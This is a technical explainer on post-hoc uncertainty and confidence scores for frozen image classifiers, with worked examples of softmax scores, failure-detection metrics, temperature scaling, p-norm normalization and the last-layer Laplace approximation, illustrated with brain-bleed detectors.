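# Post-hoc uncertainty estimation for frozen or already-validated neural networks

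## Frozen networks, silent failures and confidence scores

Post-hoc uncertainty estimation is the practice of attaching a measure of uncertainty to a neural network after its training has ended, without touching its weights, the numbers that training sets. A network whose weights nobody will change again is a frozen network. Often a network is frozen because its maker has tested it and won approval for it, and would have to repeat much of that work after retraining. Sometimes the people who rely on the network simply have no access to its insides. Either way it gives an output for every input, including the inputs on which the output is wrong. Post-hoc methods try to pick out those wrong outputs by giving each one a number, a confidence score, meant to be lower when the output is wrong. (An uncertainty score is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

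Medical imaging uses many frozen networks. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 2025, and that most deployed systems lack robust performance monitoring. One kind of device checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. It reports only whether there is a bleed, with no indication of how far a radiologist should rely on the result. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, ran an FDA-cleared detector of this kind on 2,919 scans, and it was wrong on 592.

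That one-in-five error rate applies to that set of scans and would be lower in most clinics. Where one patient in twenty has a bleed, the detector's "no bleed" results were right 98% of the time. Routine use still produces many errors. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) followed a commercial detector through 48,208 exams, 3,136 of them with a bleed. The detector found 81.5% of the bleeds and missed about 580, compared with a detection rate of 93.6% in the figures behind its FDA clearance. The count is approximate because a language model took the true labels from radiologists' reports. A silent failure is a wrong prediction that reaches the user or the next component with no warning.

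Fang and colleagues added a post-hoc check to the detector without examining its internals or altering it. They trained five more networks on the same task and counted how many agreed with the detector on each scan. At least one of the five disagreed on 454 of the detector's 592 errors, and all five made the same mistake on the other 138. At least one also disagreed on 848 scans that the detector had got right, so a radiologist who rechecked every disputed scan would recheck 1,302 scans, 45% of the total, to find 454 errors. Fang and colleagues used stricter thresholds, counting a "no bleed" result as doubtful only when all five networks disagreed with it.

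Five extra networks are a lot to add, but a hospital with no access to the device's internals has few other options. A manufacturer can use a lighter method because it can read the network's intermediate values. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, distinguish training-based approaches, which treat the network as part of what has to be learned, from post-hoc approaches, which keep it fixed and modify or replace only the confidence score. *TriScore* (2026), a post-hoc method, computes its score from the outputs of a frozen image classifier and needs only ordinary validation images to set its constants.

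### From an image to a predicted class

A classifier is a network that assigns each input one class from a fixed list. A toy classifier might have three classes: cat, dog and truck. It receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, and each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it. The numbers that enter the last layer are called features. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, but the toy has only two, which are 2 and 1 for one particular photograph.

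The last layer holds a row of weights for each class and computes one weighted sum per row. Let the weights be 1.5 and 0 for cat, 0.5 and 1 for dog, −1 and 1 for truck. The sums are then 3, 2 and −1. These are the logits, the numbers that leave the last layer. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

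The three powers are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, and their total is 27.8, so the probabilities are 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck. The predicted class is cat because it has the largest probability. That probability, 0.72, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that researchers compare other confidence scores against.

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, so a classifier that knows only cats, dogs and trucks must split its probability for a photograph of an airplane among those three. The split can be very uneven. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a cat-dog classifier can assign an airplane to one class with high probability if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits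 of 13, 12 and 9 give the same top probability, 0.72, as 3, 2 and −1, so the probabilities lose any information in the logits' overall size. This is one reason why some post-hoc methods use the logits, and others use the features from which the logits are computed.

### Failures, calibration and foreign inputs

Failure detection uses a score to separate a network's wrong predictions from its correct ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the task by pairing the classifier with a confidence score *g*(*x*) and a threshold τ. The system accepts a prediction if *g*(*x*) is at least τ and withholds it otherwise. Each prediction has a failure label, which is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and a good score is low where the label is 1. A monitor combines a score with a threshold and an action,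 such as sending a scan to a radiologist for a full read.

Jaeger and colleagues stress that a system can have fewer silent failures either by making fewer errors or by detecting more of the errors that remain. If the network is frozen, only detection can be improved.

Failure detection is easy to confuse with calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities are right on average, so that 80% of the predictions it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. If a classifier with 80% accuracy gave every prediction 0.8, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores could not separate right predictions from wrong ones. If it instead gave 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.98 to every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, because predictions at 0.98 would never be right, but a threshold of 0.985 would catch every error. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that ranking is enough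 for any use that only sorts predictions into accepted and rejected, because users can choose the cut-off on validation data, for instance to reject 20% of cases, without reading the score as a probability. The two aims can conflict, and Cattelan and Silva cite several studies in which tuning for calibration made it harder to identify which predictions to reject. Calibration does matter where a person reads the number. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) give the example of a model that is 95% confident in the wrong class, whose output a person may never question.

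The other neighboring task is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which aims to find inputs from a different distribution than the training data. It seems useful as a safety check because networks often do badly on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't directly identify wrong predictions. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. If it labels a picture of an ape "ape", the prediction is correct even if that breed was absent from the training set. The classifier may also mistake a bear for an ape because a tree half hides it, even though that kind of bear was well represented in training.

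In their experiments on BREEDS, an image benchmark whose second test set contains unseen sub-types of the known categories, a convolutional network correctly classified 92.7% of the familiar images and 63.6% of the unfamiliar ones. Given 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector would reject all the unfamiliar images, discarding 636 correct predictions along with 364 wrong ones. It would also accept 73 wrong predictions on familiar images.

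A method can be excellent at OOD detection and mediocre at failure detection. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that, in recent studies, techniques optimized for OOD detection generally do worse at failure detection. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which deals with networks for tabular data, separates harmful shifts, which lower accuracy, from benign ones, which do not, and bases its alarm on harm instead of distance.

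Detecting foreign inputs and detecting failures are the same task only when the input belongs to no known class, such as a meerkat or a house number shown to the ape-and-bear classifier, because every possible output is then wrong. Li and colleagues are pessimistic even about this case. A network trained only to tell trucks from cars doesn't have to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so its features and logits may not contain the information needed to detect the dog.

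Much of the literature sorts uncertainty by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If a patient moved during a CT scan, the blurred image may not show whether there is a bleed, and more training scans of the same quality would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A network that saw few old, healed-over bleeds during training has high epistemic uncertainty about them, and more examples would reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the division is a modeling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the chosen model class and inputs. The origin matters less for failure detection, because a prediction can be wrong for either reason. Jaeger and colleagues compared the scores designed for each kind and could not cleanly separate the two in practice.

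### Three senses of "unchanged"

Advocates of post-hoc methods often say that the network stays unchanged. This can mean that the weights, every prediction, or the running software stays the same, and a method can satisfy one of these conditions without the others.

All post-hoc methods keep a network's weights fixed by definition, but they can still change its predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs a network many times while switching off random units and averages the results. The averaged output may favor a different class from the original one, and Jaeger and colleagues note that the averaged classifier will most likely make a different set of errors. A method is prediction-preserving if it leaves every output of the original network unchanged and only adds a score.

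Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, which can change a system's behavior even though the predicted class stays the same. With a constant of 2, the toy classifier's logits become 1.5, 1 and −0.5, and its probabilities become 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The predicted class is still cat. But if the next component in the system acts only on probabilities above 0.6, it would have acted on the original 0.72 and does not act on 0.57. The system's behavior is preserved if that component still receives the 0.72 and the 0.57 is passed on separately as a confidence score.

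Keeping the software the same is the hardest of the three. A method that reads the features needs code to extract them, and a method that runs the network several times needs time and memory. The quality of a confidence score can also depend on the numerical precision used to compute it, which few people would think to document. Jaeger and colleagues took a vision transformer, a common type of image network, with 98.76% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set, and computed the MSP at different precisions. A random correct prediction had a higher MSP than a random wrong one about 95% of the time at 64 bits, 86% at the default 32 bits, and 69% at 16 bits. The weights were the same each time, but rounding turned many large probabilities into exactly 1, which erased the order among them.

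Post-hoc methods differ in what they leave unchanged. Fang and colleagues' five outside networks leave the detector the same in all three senses, although the hospital now runs more software around it. A score computed from the features keeps the weights and can keep the predictions, but requires new code. Averaging predictions over altered copies of the input keeps only the weights if the average replaces the original output. These differences matter because an approval rests on evidence about the network's outputs.

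### Measuring a confidence score

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident, and those at ranks 4 and 9 are wrong. Setting a confidence threshold means accepting every prediction down to some rank. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions.

| Accept down to rank | Prediction at this rank | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
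|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | correct | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | correct | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.4 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | correct | 0.6 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | correct | 0.7 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | correct | 0.8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.9 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | correct | 1.0 | 2 | 0.200 |

At full coverage, the selective risk is the classifier's error rate, here 0.2. If a hospital accepted the brain-bleed detector's result only when all five outside networks agreed, coverage would be 55% (1,617 of 2,919 scans) and selective risk would be 8.5% (138 errors among those scans), down from 20.3% with no monitor.

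Failure AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. If ten predictions are ranked from most to least confident and the two wrong ones are at ranks 4 and 9, there are 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. Three correct predictions rank above the first error and seven above the second, so the correct prediction has the higher score in 10 of the 16 pairs, and failure AUROC is 0.625. Random scores would get 0.5 on average, and scores that ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one would get 1.

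AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, and lower is better. The ten values in the last column add up to 1.307, so AURC is about 0.131. This value is hard to interpret without reference values. With two errors in ten, the best possible ranking puts both at the bottom and gives 0.031, while a random ranking gives 0.2 on average. The confidence score in the example is therefore somewhat better than chance but far from the best. Conventions differ slightly between papers. Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines, which would give 0.121 here, and report AURC multiplied by 1,000.

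The two measures part ways once accuracy varies, as four imaginary classifiers with ten predictions each make plain:

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.131 |
| 3, 10 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.153 |
| 3, 5, 8, 9 | 60% | 0.625 | 0.282 |
| 4, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.810 | 0.141 |

The classifier with 60% accuracy makes twice as many errors as the original one and has the same failure AUROC. Cattelan and Silva describe the measure as "blind to the classifier performance". It compares right predictions with wrong ones and ignores how many there are of each. In the last row, the original classifier gets one more prediction wrong, the one at rank 10, yet its failure AUROC rises from 0.625 to 0.810 because the new error is easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues raise this objection to studies that train a network and its confidence score together, since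 such training can reduce accuracy, add easy errors, and appear to improve failure detection.

AURC gets worse in that case, as it should. At full coverage every error counts, however low its score. AURC also gives more weight to errors with high confidence. An error at rank *k* raises the selective risk at every coverage from that rank down, so among *N* predictions it adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=k}^{N}\frac{1}{j}$$

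to the total. In a list of ten, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010. This is why errors at ranks 3 and 10 give a higher AURC than errors at ranks 4 and 9, even though accuracy and failure AUROC are identical.

Failure AUROC is a fair measure of ranking for frozen networks when every method under comparison preserves the network's predictions, because all the scores are then evaluated on the same correct and incorrect predictions. If a method changes predictions, or the comparison includes a retrained network with different errors, AURC is the safer choice.

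A weakness of AURC is that it averages over every threshold, while a working monitor uses only one. Coverage of 0.1 counts as much as coverage of 0.9, although nobody would install a bleed detector that passed only a tenth of its results. Cattelan and Silva note that when the risk-coverage curves of two scores cross, which score is better depends on the chosen operating point, which AURC cannot show. In the ten-prediction example, a monitor that accepts the top eight catches the error at rank 9, raises a false alarm on the correct prediction at rank 10, and accepts the error at rank 4 without warning.

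## Scores computed from the network's own outputs

The post-hoc scores that need the least computation use only the logits, which the network already computes when it classifies an input. They require no extra run of the network and almost no extra code, so a more elaborate method is worth adding only if it performs better. In the table below, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the largest and second-largest logits, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the softmax probabilities of those two classes. The last two columns show each score for the toy cat, dog and truck classifier, first with its original logits and then with 10 added to each logit.

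| Confidence score | Formula | Logits 3, 2, −1 | Logits 13, 12, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | *p*₁ | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Softmax margin | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Negative entropy | Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Negative Gini index | Σ *p*ₖ² − 1 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Logit margin | *z*₁ − *z*₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum logit | *z*₁ | 3 | 13 |
| Energy score | log Σ exp(*z*ₖ) | 3.33 | 13.33 |

Entropy and the Gini index measure how widely the probability is spread over the classes, so negating either one gives a confidence score. Only the maximum logit and the energy score change when the same constant is added to every logit.

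With two classes, MSP, entropy and the logit margin rank inputs identically (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026, *The Margin Knows the Background*). With three or more, they can disagree. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of two images with probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The first has the higher MSP (0.60 against 0.55), but the second has the larger softmax margin (0.32 against 0.21). Settling which score is better for a given network can take many labels. For one VGG image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, it took about 6,690 labels to certify that the best of MSP, entropy and softmax margin beat the other two.

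### Chow's rule

MSP is the baseline for theoretical as well as historical reasons. C. K. Chow proved in 1970 that if a classifier's probabilities are the true ones, no other confidence score is better for rejecting errors. Suppose that photographs like the toy example show a cat 72% of the time. Then the prediction "cat" has a 28% chance of being wrong, whatever else one computes from the photograph. Accepting the 80% of predictions with the highest *p*₁ gives the fewest expected errors at that acceptance rate, because swapping any of them for a rejected prediction can't lower the expected number of errors.

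Even the best score can be poor at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. If the images are so blurred that the true probability of being correct is close to 0.6 for every prediction, then about 40% of the predictions are wrong and there is no way to tell which from the images.

MSP is optimal as long as it ranks predictions correctly, even if its probabilities are wrong. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by raising the true probability to the power of 1,000. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.00004, which is badly wrong as a probability, but the ranking doesn't change.

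If errors in the probabilities change how inputs rank by confidence, Chow's rule no longer implies that MSP is the best score, and another function of the same logits may do better. This can happen even when the network is well calibrated. Cattelan and Silva still see a reason to expect MSP to be hard to beat. The standard training loss rewards a network for estimating the true probabilities, so training should already have found any simple correction to the logits. But developers often choose training settings for accuracy alone, which may leave room for a simple correction.

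### Temperature scaling

The best-known correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant *T*, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A *T* above 1 flattens the probabilities and a *T* below 1 sharpens them. To choose *T*, the maker runs the frozen network once on labeled images not used in training and stores the logits. The maker then computes the probabilities for each candidate *T* and scores them, usually by the negative log-likelihood. This is the average of −log of the probability given to the true class, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The maker uses the *T* with the best score for every later input.

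The predicted class never changes. With two classes, the order of the confidences between inputs can't change either, because MSP is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}}$$

which rises with the logit margin at any temperature. A third class breaks this. Here are the MSPs for two inputs to a three-class network:

| *T* | Input A: logits 3, 2, −1 | Input B: logits 3, 1.5, 1.5 | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
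| 2 | 0.574 | 0.514 | A |
| 1 | 0.721 | 0.691 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.909 | B |

Input B leads its runner-up by 1.5 and input A leads by 1, but B has two classes tied for second while A has one runner-up. At a high temperature, both of B's runners-up take a good share of the probability. At a low temperature, the size of the lead matters most, and Cattelan and Silva show that the MSP ranking approaches the logit margin ranking as *T* approaches 0. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images rank A, B, C at a temperature of 1, B, A, C at 0.3, and A, C, B at 3.

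*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that rescaling the logits can make a softmax-based score look better or worse without changing accuracy, and that no scale is the natural one. This complicates comparisons between scores.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration on three CIFAR-100 networks but left the ranking of errors largely unchanged. They also explain why some other calibration methods can't improve the ranking. Applying an always-increasing function to all the confidences preserves their order. Histogram binning makes the ranking worse because it replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, which creates ties.

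Cattelan and Silva improved the results of temperature scaling by choosing the *T* that gave the lowest AURC on the held-out images. This *T* was generally below 1. The temperature that gives calibrated probabilities can therefore be quite different from the one that best detects errors.

### Repairing the score on 84 ImageNet classifiers

That result comes from a study of 84 pretrained classifiers for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some were very accurate but surprisingly bad at flagging their own mistakes. Cattelan and Silva randomly split 50,000 labeled images ten times into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and tried each score with and without corrections to the logits.

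The correction that came out on top was *p*-norm normalization. It subtracts the mean logit μ from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result as the confidence score:

$$\frac{z_1-\mu}{\left(\sum_k |z_k-\mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The exponent *p* is the only parameter to tune, and trying the whole numbers from 0 to 10 is enough. Increasing *p* reduces the influence of small logits.

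A network with 1,000 classes can spread a lot of probability over hundreds of classes that are not serious contenders. In EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and lower together contributed twice as much as the runner-up to the softmax sum, but about 2% as much as the runner-up to the *p*-norm. Cattelan and Silva argue that these small logits are the least reliable, so removing their influence improves a score.

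To compare networks of different accuracy, they rescaled AURC so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. This is how the main scores did on two of the networks:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| MSP, *T* chosen for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
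| MSP, *T* chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Maximum logit after *p*-norm | 0.169 | 0.202 |

EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst MSP ranking in an earlier survey. *p*-norm normalization reduced its rescaled AURC by 62%, and the plain logit margin achieved most of that reduction without tuning or labels. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, MSP was already as good as any other score. Across the whole collection, *p*-norm normalization gave a considerable gain on 58 networks, and keeping MSP was the sensible choice for the other 26.

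With MSP as the score for EfficientNet-V2-XL, no threshold brought the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. At low coverage the error rate rose again as the threshold got stricter, which means that some of the network's most confident predictions were wrong. After the *p*-norm correction, a 2% error rate was available at 55.3% coverage. The correction did not change the weights or the predicted classes.

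When each of the 84 networks used its best-performing score, AURC followed accuracy almost perfectly. Poor error detection was therefore no longer a reason to avoid an accurate network.

### Labels needed, and shifted images

Tuning *p* takes few labels. Fewer than 500 labeled images, less than one for every two classes, were enough to get close to the best result on ImageNet, and fewer than 100 were enough on CIFAR-100. Methods that also fit a temperature lost much more when the tuning set shrank. Setting *p* to 5 for every network gave an average gain of 0.0681, against 0.0686 with tuning, so the labels are mainly useful for finding out whether a network is one of the 58 that gain or the 26 that don't. The averages don't settle this, because they count only the gains and assume that the maker falls back on MSP where there is none.

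Cattelan and Silva did all the tuning on clean images, then tested the scores on two datasets that differ from the tuning set. ImageNetV2 is an independently collected new version of the test set, and ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. A network that gained on the original test set gained about as much on ImageNetV2.

One of the networks, a ResNet-50, had 80.8% accuracy on clean images and 58.9% at the second strength of corruption. Restoring 80.8% accuracy among accepted predictions limited coverage to 52.3% with MSP and 58.6% with the *p*-norm score. On ImageNetV2 the two coverages were 76.2% and 78.7%. The *p*-norm score's gains are modest, and they assume a threshold that suits the shifted images. A hospital or carmaker would have to set that threshold without seeing many such images.

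### Why some networks have broken scores

Cattelan and Silva found that networks that gave very high probabilities tended to rank their errors well, while those with room for improvement tended to be underconfident. This contradicted their initial hypothesis that overconfidence was behind poor ranking.

Xia and colleagues traced at least part of the problem to label smoothing, a common training technique that improves accuracy. It lowers the true class's training target slightly from the usual 1 and spreads the difference evenly over all the classes. The researchers trained networks from scratch on ImageNet and on street scenes, changing only the amount of smoothing, and more smoothing gave worse rankings. With a limit of 1% error among accepted predictions on ImageNet, all the smoothed networks had close to zero coverage. In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both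 labeled part of a sidewalk as road, but the smoothed network was far more confident.

Smoothing every target by the same amount would preserve the ranking of predictions by confidence if the network matched the targets perfectly, but real networks don't. By analyzing the training gradients, Xia and colleagues found that smoothing lowers the largest logit most on predictions that are probably right and least on those that are probably wrong, which is the opposite of what failure detection needs. Normalizing the logits after training recovered the lost performance. A manufacturer with a frozen network can check its training records for label smoothing, which many ImageNet recipes include by default. If it was used, there is reason to doubt the network's MSP scores.

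### Rounding in the softmax

Rounding in the softmax can also spoil a ranking, for reasons unrelated to training. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default, a top logit that leads all the others by about 17 gives a probability stored as exactly 1, so predictions with larger leads all tie. At 64 bits the lead has to be about 37. Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding affected 82% of their vision transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions at 32 bits and 2% at 64 bits. The transformer's failure AUROC was 0.86 at 32 bits and 0.95 at 64 bits, and its AURC was more than three times as high at 32 bits. A smaller convolutional network on the same images had the same failure AUROC at both precisions.

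To reduce rounding in the softmax, Jaeger and colleagues recommend first converting the logits to 64 bits or applying temperature scaling. Temperature scaling reduces the rounding only when the temperature is above 1. Temperatures below 1 widen the gaps between logits and make the rounding worse, and most of the temperatures that Cattelan and Silva found best for ranking errors were below 1. Converting to 64 bits is therefore safer. The logit margin and the *p*-norm score avoid this rounding because they don't use the softmax.

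An approved product may output probabilities but not logits. If it outputs every class's probability, the *p*-norm score can still be computed, because the logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits up to a constant, and subtracting their mean removes the constant. If it outputs only the top probability, inputs for which that value has rounded to 1 cannot be ranked against each other.

### Tests on newer networks

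The comparisons published in 2026 mostly confirm that MSP is hard to beat, though they omit the strongest alternatives. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 19 existing post-hoc methods on frozen ImageNet classifiers, using corrupted images, photographs that networks tend to misclassify, and artistic renditions. On a vision transformer, the average failure AUROC was 0.854 for MSP, 0.851 for a score equivalent to the Gini index, 0.802 for the maximum logit and 0.774 for the energy score. MSP also outperformed the logit-based scores on the other two networks the paper reports in detail, one of which is an EfficientNet-B4. But the 19 methods include neither the logit margin nor the *p*-norm, and in the 84-classifier study the *p*-norm cut the rescaled AURC of an EfficientNet-B4 from 0.298 to 0.165.

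In an ImageNet benchmark with a ResNet-50, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found in *probly* that a single ordinary network was highly competitive with much more computationally intensive methods at choosing which predictions to reject.

Sahoo and colleagues studied frozen vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. At a target coverage of 80%, using the maximum logit instead of the logit margin raised the error rate among accepted images by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The increase was about 4 points on NICO++, which shows everyday objects in six settings.

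On Waterbirds, however, the margin rejected some groups of images much more often than others. Coverage of the least-covered group was 13 to 22 points below overall coverage, compared with 4 to 6 points below for the maximum logit. Swapping the backgrounds behind the same birds changed the margin, so part of the apparent confidence about the bird comes from agreement between the bird and its background. But on NICO++, with one of the three models, adding random noise to the margin did at least as well as the maximum logit on both error rate and evenness of coverage.

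All of these scores depend on the features only through the logits, and most reduce the logits to a single number. Shin and Kim calculate that small changes along 767 of the 768 feature directions of their vision transformer have no first-order effect on MSP. This is not a particular weakness of MSP, since the same count holds for any single smooth score. In a two-class detector with hundreds of features, changes along most feature directions leave both logits exactly unchanged, so no formula applied to the logits can detect them.

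## Uncertainty about the last layer's weights

A score computed from the features can reflect changes that don't affect the logits. The last-layer Laplace approximation computes such a score from the features and the last layer's weights. Its premise is that a network's trained weights are only one of many settings that fit the training data about equally well. If the other settings would give an input a very different logit, the network's logit for that input is a weak basis for a prediction.

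### A Gaussian around the trained weights

Training looks for the weights with the lowest loss. For most classifiers, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the training labels plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) interprets both terms as negative log probabilities. The first is one by definition. Weight decay is, up to a constant, the negative log of a Gaussian prior centered on zero, a distribution that makes small weights more probable than large ones before any data come in. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so by Bayes' rule *e* to the power of minus the loss is proportional to the posterior, the probability of the weights given the training data. The weights with the lowest loss are therefore the most probable weights.

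Nobody can compute the full posterior of a large network. The Laplace approximation, an idea from the 18th century, replaces it with a Gaussian centered on the trained weights θ\*. The slope of the loss is zero at its lowest point, so close to that point only the curvature matters:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Raising *e* to minus this expression gives a Gaussian with covariance matrix *H*⁻¹. For a single weight, higher curvature means less uncertainty. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, while a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.

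Each part of the loss contributes to the curvature. The contribution of the data varies by direction. Weight decay adds the same amount λ in every direction, and λ is the prior precision, the inverse of the prior's variance. The covariance is therefore

$$\Sigma = (H_{\text{data}} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

A network with 25 million weights would need a matrix of 625 trillion entries. The last-layer version avoids this by holding all earlier layers fixed and treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Each input then has fixed features φ, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. If the weights follow a Gaussian with covariance Σ, the logit follows a Gaussian too. Its mean is the original logit, and its variance is

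$$v = \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$$

### The two-class case

A two-class network such as a bleed detector needs only one logit *m*. The sigmoid function σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m*)) turns it into the probability of a bleed. In this case the data's share of the curvature has a simple form:

$$H_{\text{data}} = \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,\phi_n\phi_n^\top$$

The sum runs over the training inputs, and *p*ₙ is the network's probability for input *n*. Each training input adds curvature in the direction of its own features, and it adds most when *p*ₙ is near 0.5. A direction in which no training input has any features has only the curvature λ from the prior.

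Suppose a toy detector has two features, and the second was zero for every training scan. Weight decay then leaves the second weight at zero. Let the first weight be 2, its data curvature 39.9, and the prior precision 0.1. The total curvature is 40 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The variances are the reciprocals, 0.025 and 10, so *v* = 0.025φ₁² + 10φ₂².

The detector's new probability is the average of σ over all the plausible values of the logit. That average has no exact formula. The usual approximation swaps the sigmoid for the probit function, the cumulative distribution of a Gaussian, which has nearly the same shape and does have an exact average. Scaling the probit so that the two curves have the same slope at zero, and then changing back to the sigmoid, gives

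$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Here are three scans with the same logit:

| Features | Logit *m* | Variance *v* | Original probability | Probability with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2, 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 40.1 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

No score computed from the logit alone can separate these scans, but the Laplace formula can because the second feature is far outside the range seen in training.

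The formula works like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, it can reorder the confidences of a two-class network, so it may rank errors differently from MSP. The divisor is always positive, so the sign of the logit, and therefore the predicted class, never changes. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove this in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* and contrast it with Monte Carlo dropout, which can move the decision boundary. The probability still changes, so the method, like temperature scaling, is prediction-preserving only if the system passes on the original output and treats the new probability as a separate score.

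Networks that predict a quantity instead of a class are simpler because they have no sigmoid. The prediction stays the same, and *v* is added to the estimated noise in the data. *CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to set the width of prediction intervals and reports modest gains over intervals that use the noise alone.

### More than two classes

With many classes, each logit *z*ₖ has its own variance *v*ₖ, and the usual extension of the formula divides each logit by its own √(1 + π*v*ₖ/8) before the softmax. If the cat, dog and truck classifier has logits 3, 2 and −1 with variances 10, 1 and 1, the divisors are 2.22, 1.18 and 1.18, and the logits become 1.35, 1.69 and −0.85. The prediction changes from cat to dog, with probabilities of 0.40 for cat and 0.56 for dog.

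If the variances were equal, all three logits would shrink by the same factor and cat would still have the largest logit. The variances differ because the training data give some classes more curvature than others, and a rare class will often have less curvature than a common one.

The extended formula is rough. Daxberger and colleagues note that it ignores correlations between the logits. It also depends on the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect the softmax. With logits of 13, 12 and 9 and the same variances, the original probabilities are unchanged, but the formula now gives dog 0.92.

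Sampling avoids this. The software draws many sets of logits from their Gaussian, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. The averaged prediction can still favor a different class than the original. Suppose all three logits are nearly equal, with cat slightly ahead, and only the dog logit is very uncertain. Dog will have the highest logit by a wide margin in about half the draws, while cat and truck split the other half, so dog gets the highest average probability. With only two classes, the top class can't change, because the difference between their logits is Gaussian and has the same sign as its mean more than half the time.

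### What the method needs

The last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet connects 2,048 features to 1,000 classes, so it has about 2 million weights, and their full covariance matrix has about 4 trillion entries. A Kronecker factorization is commonly used to approximate this matrix with two smaller ones, one for the features and one for the classes, which together have about 5.2 million entries. An even smaller approximation keeps only the variance of each weight, but Daxberger and colleagues found that it performed significantly worse.

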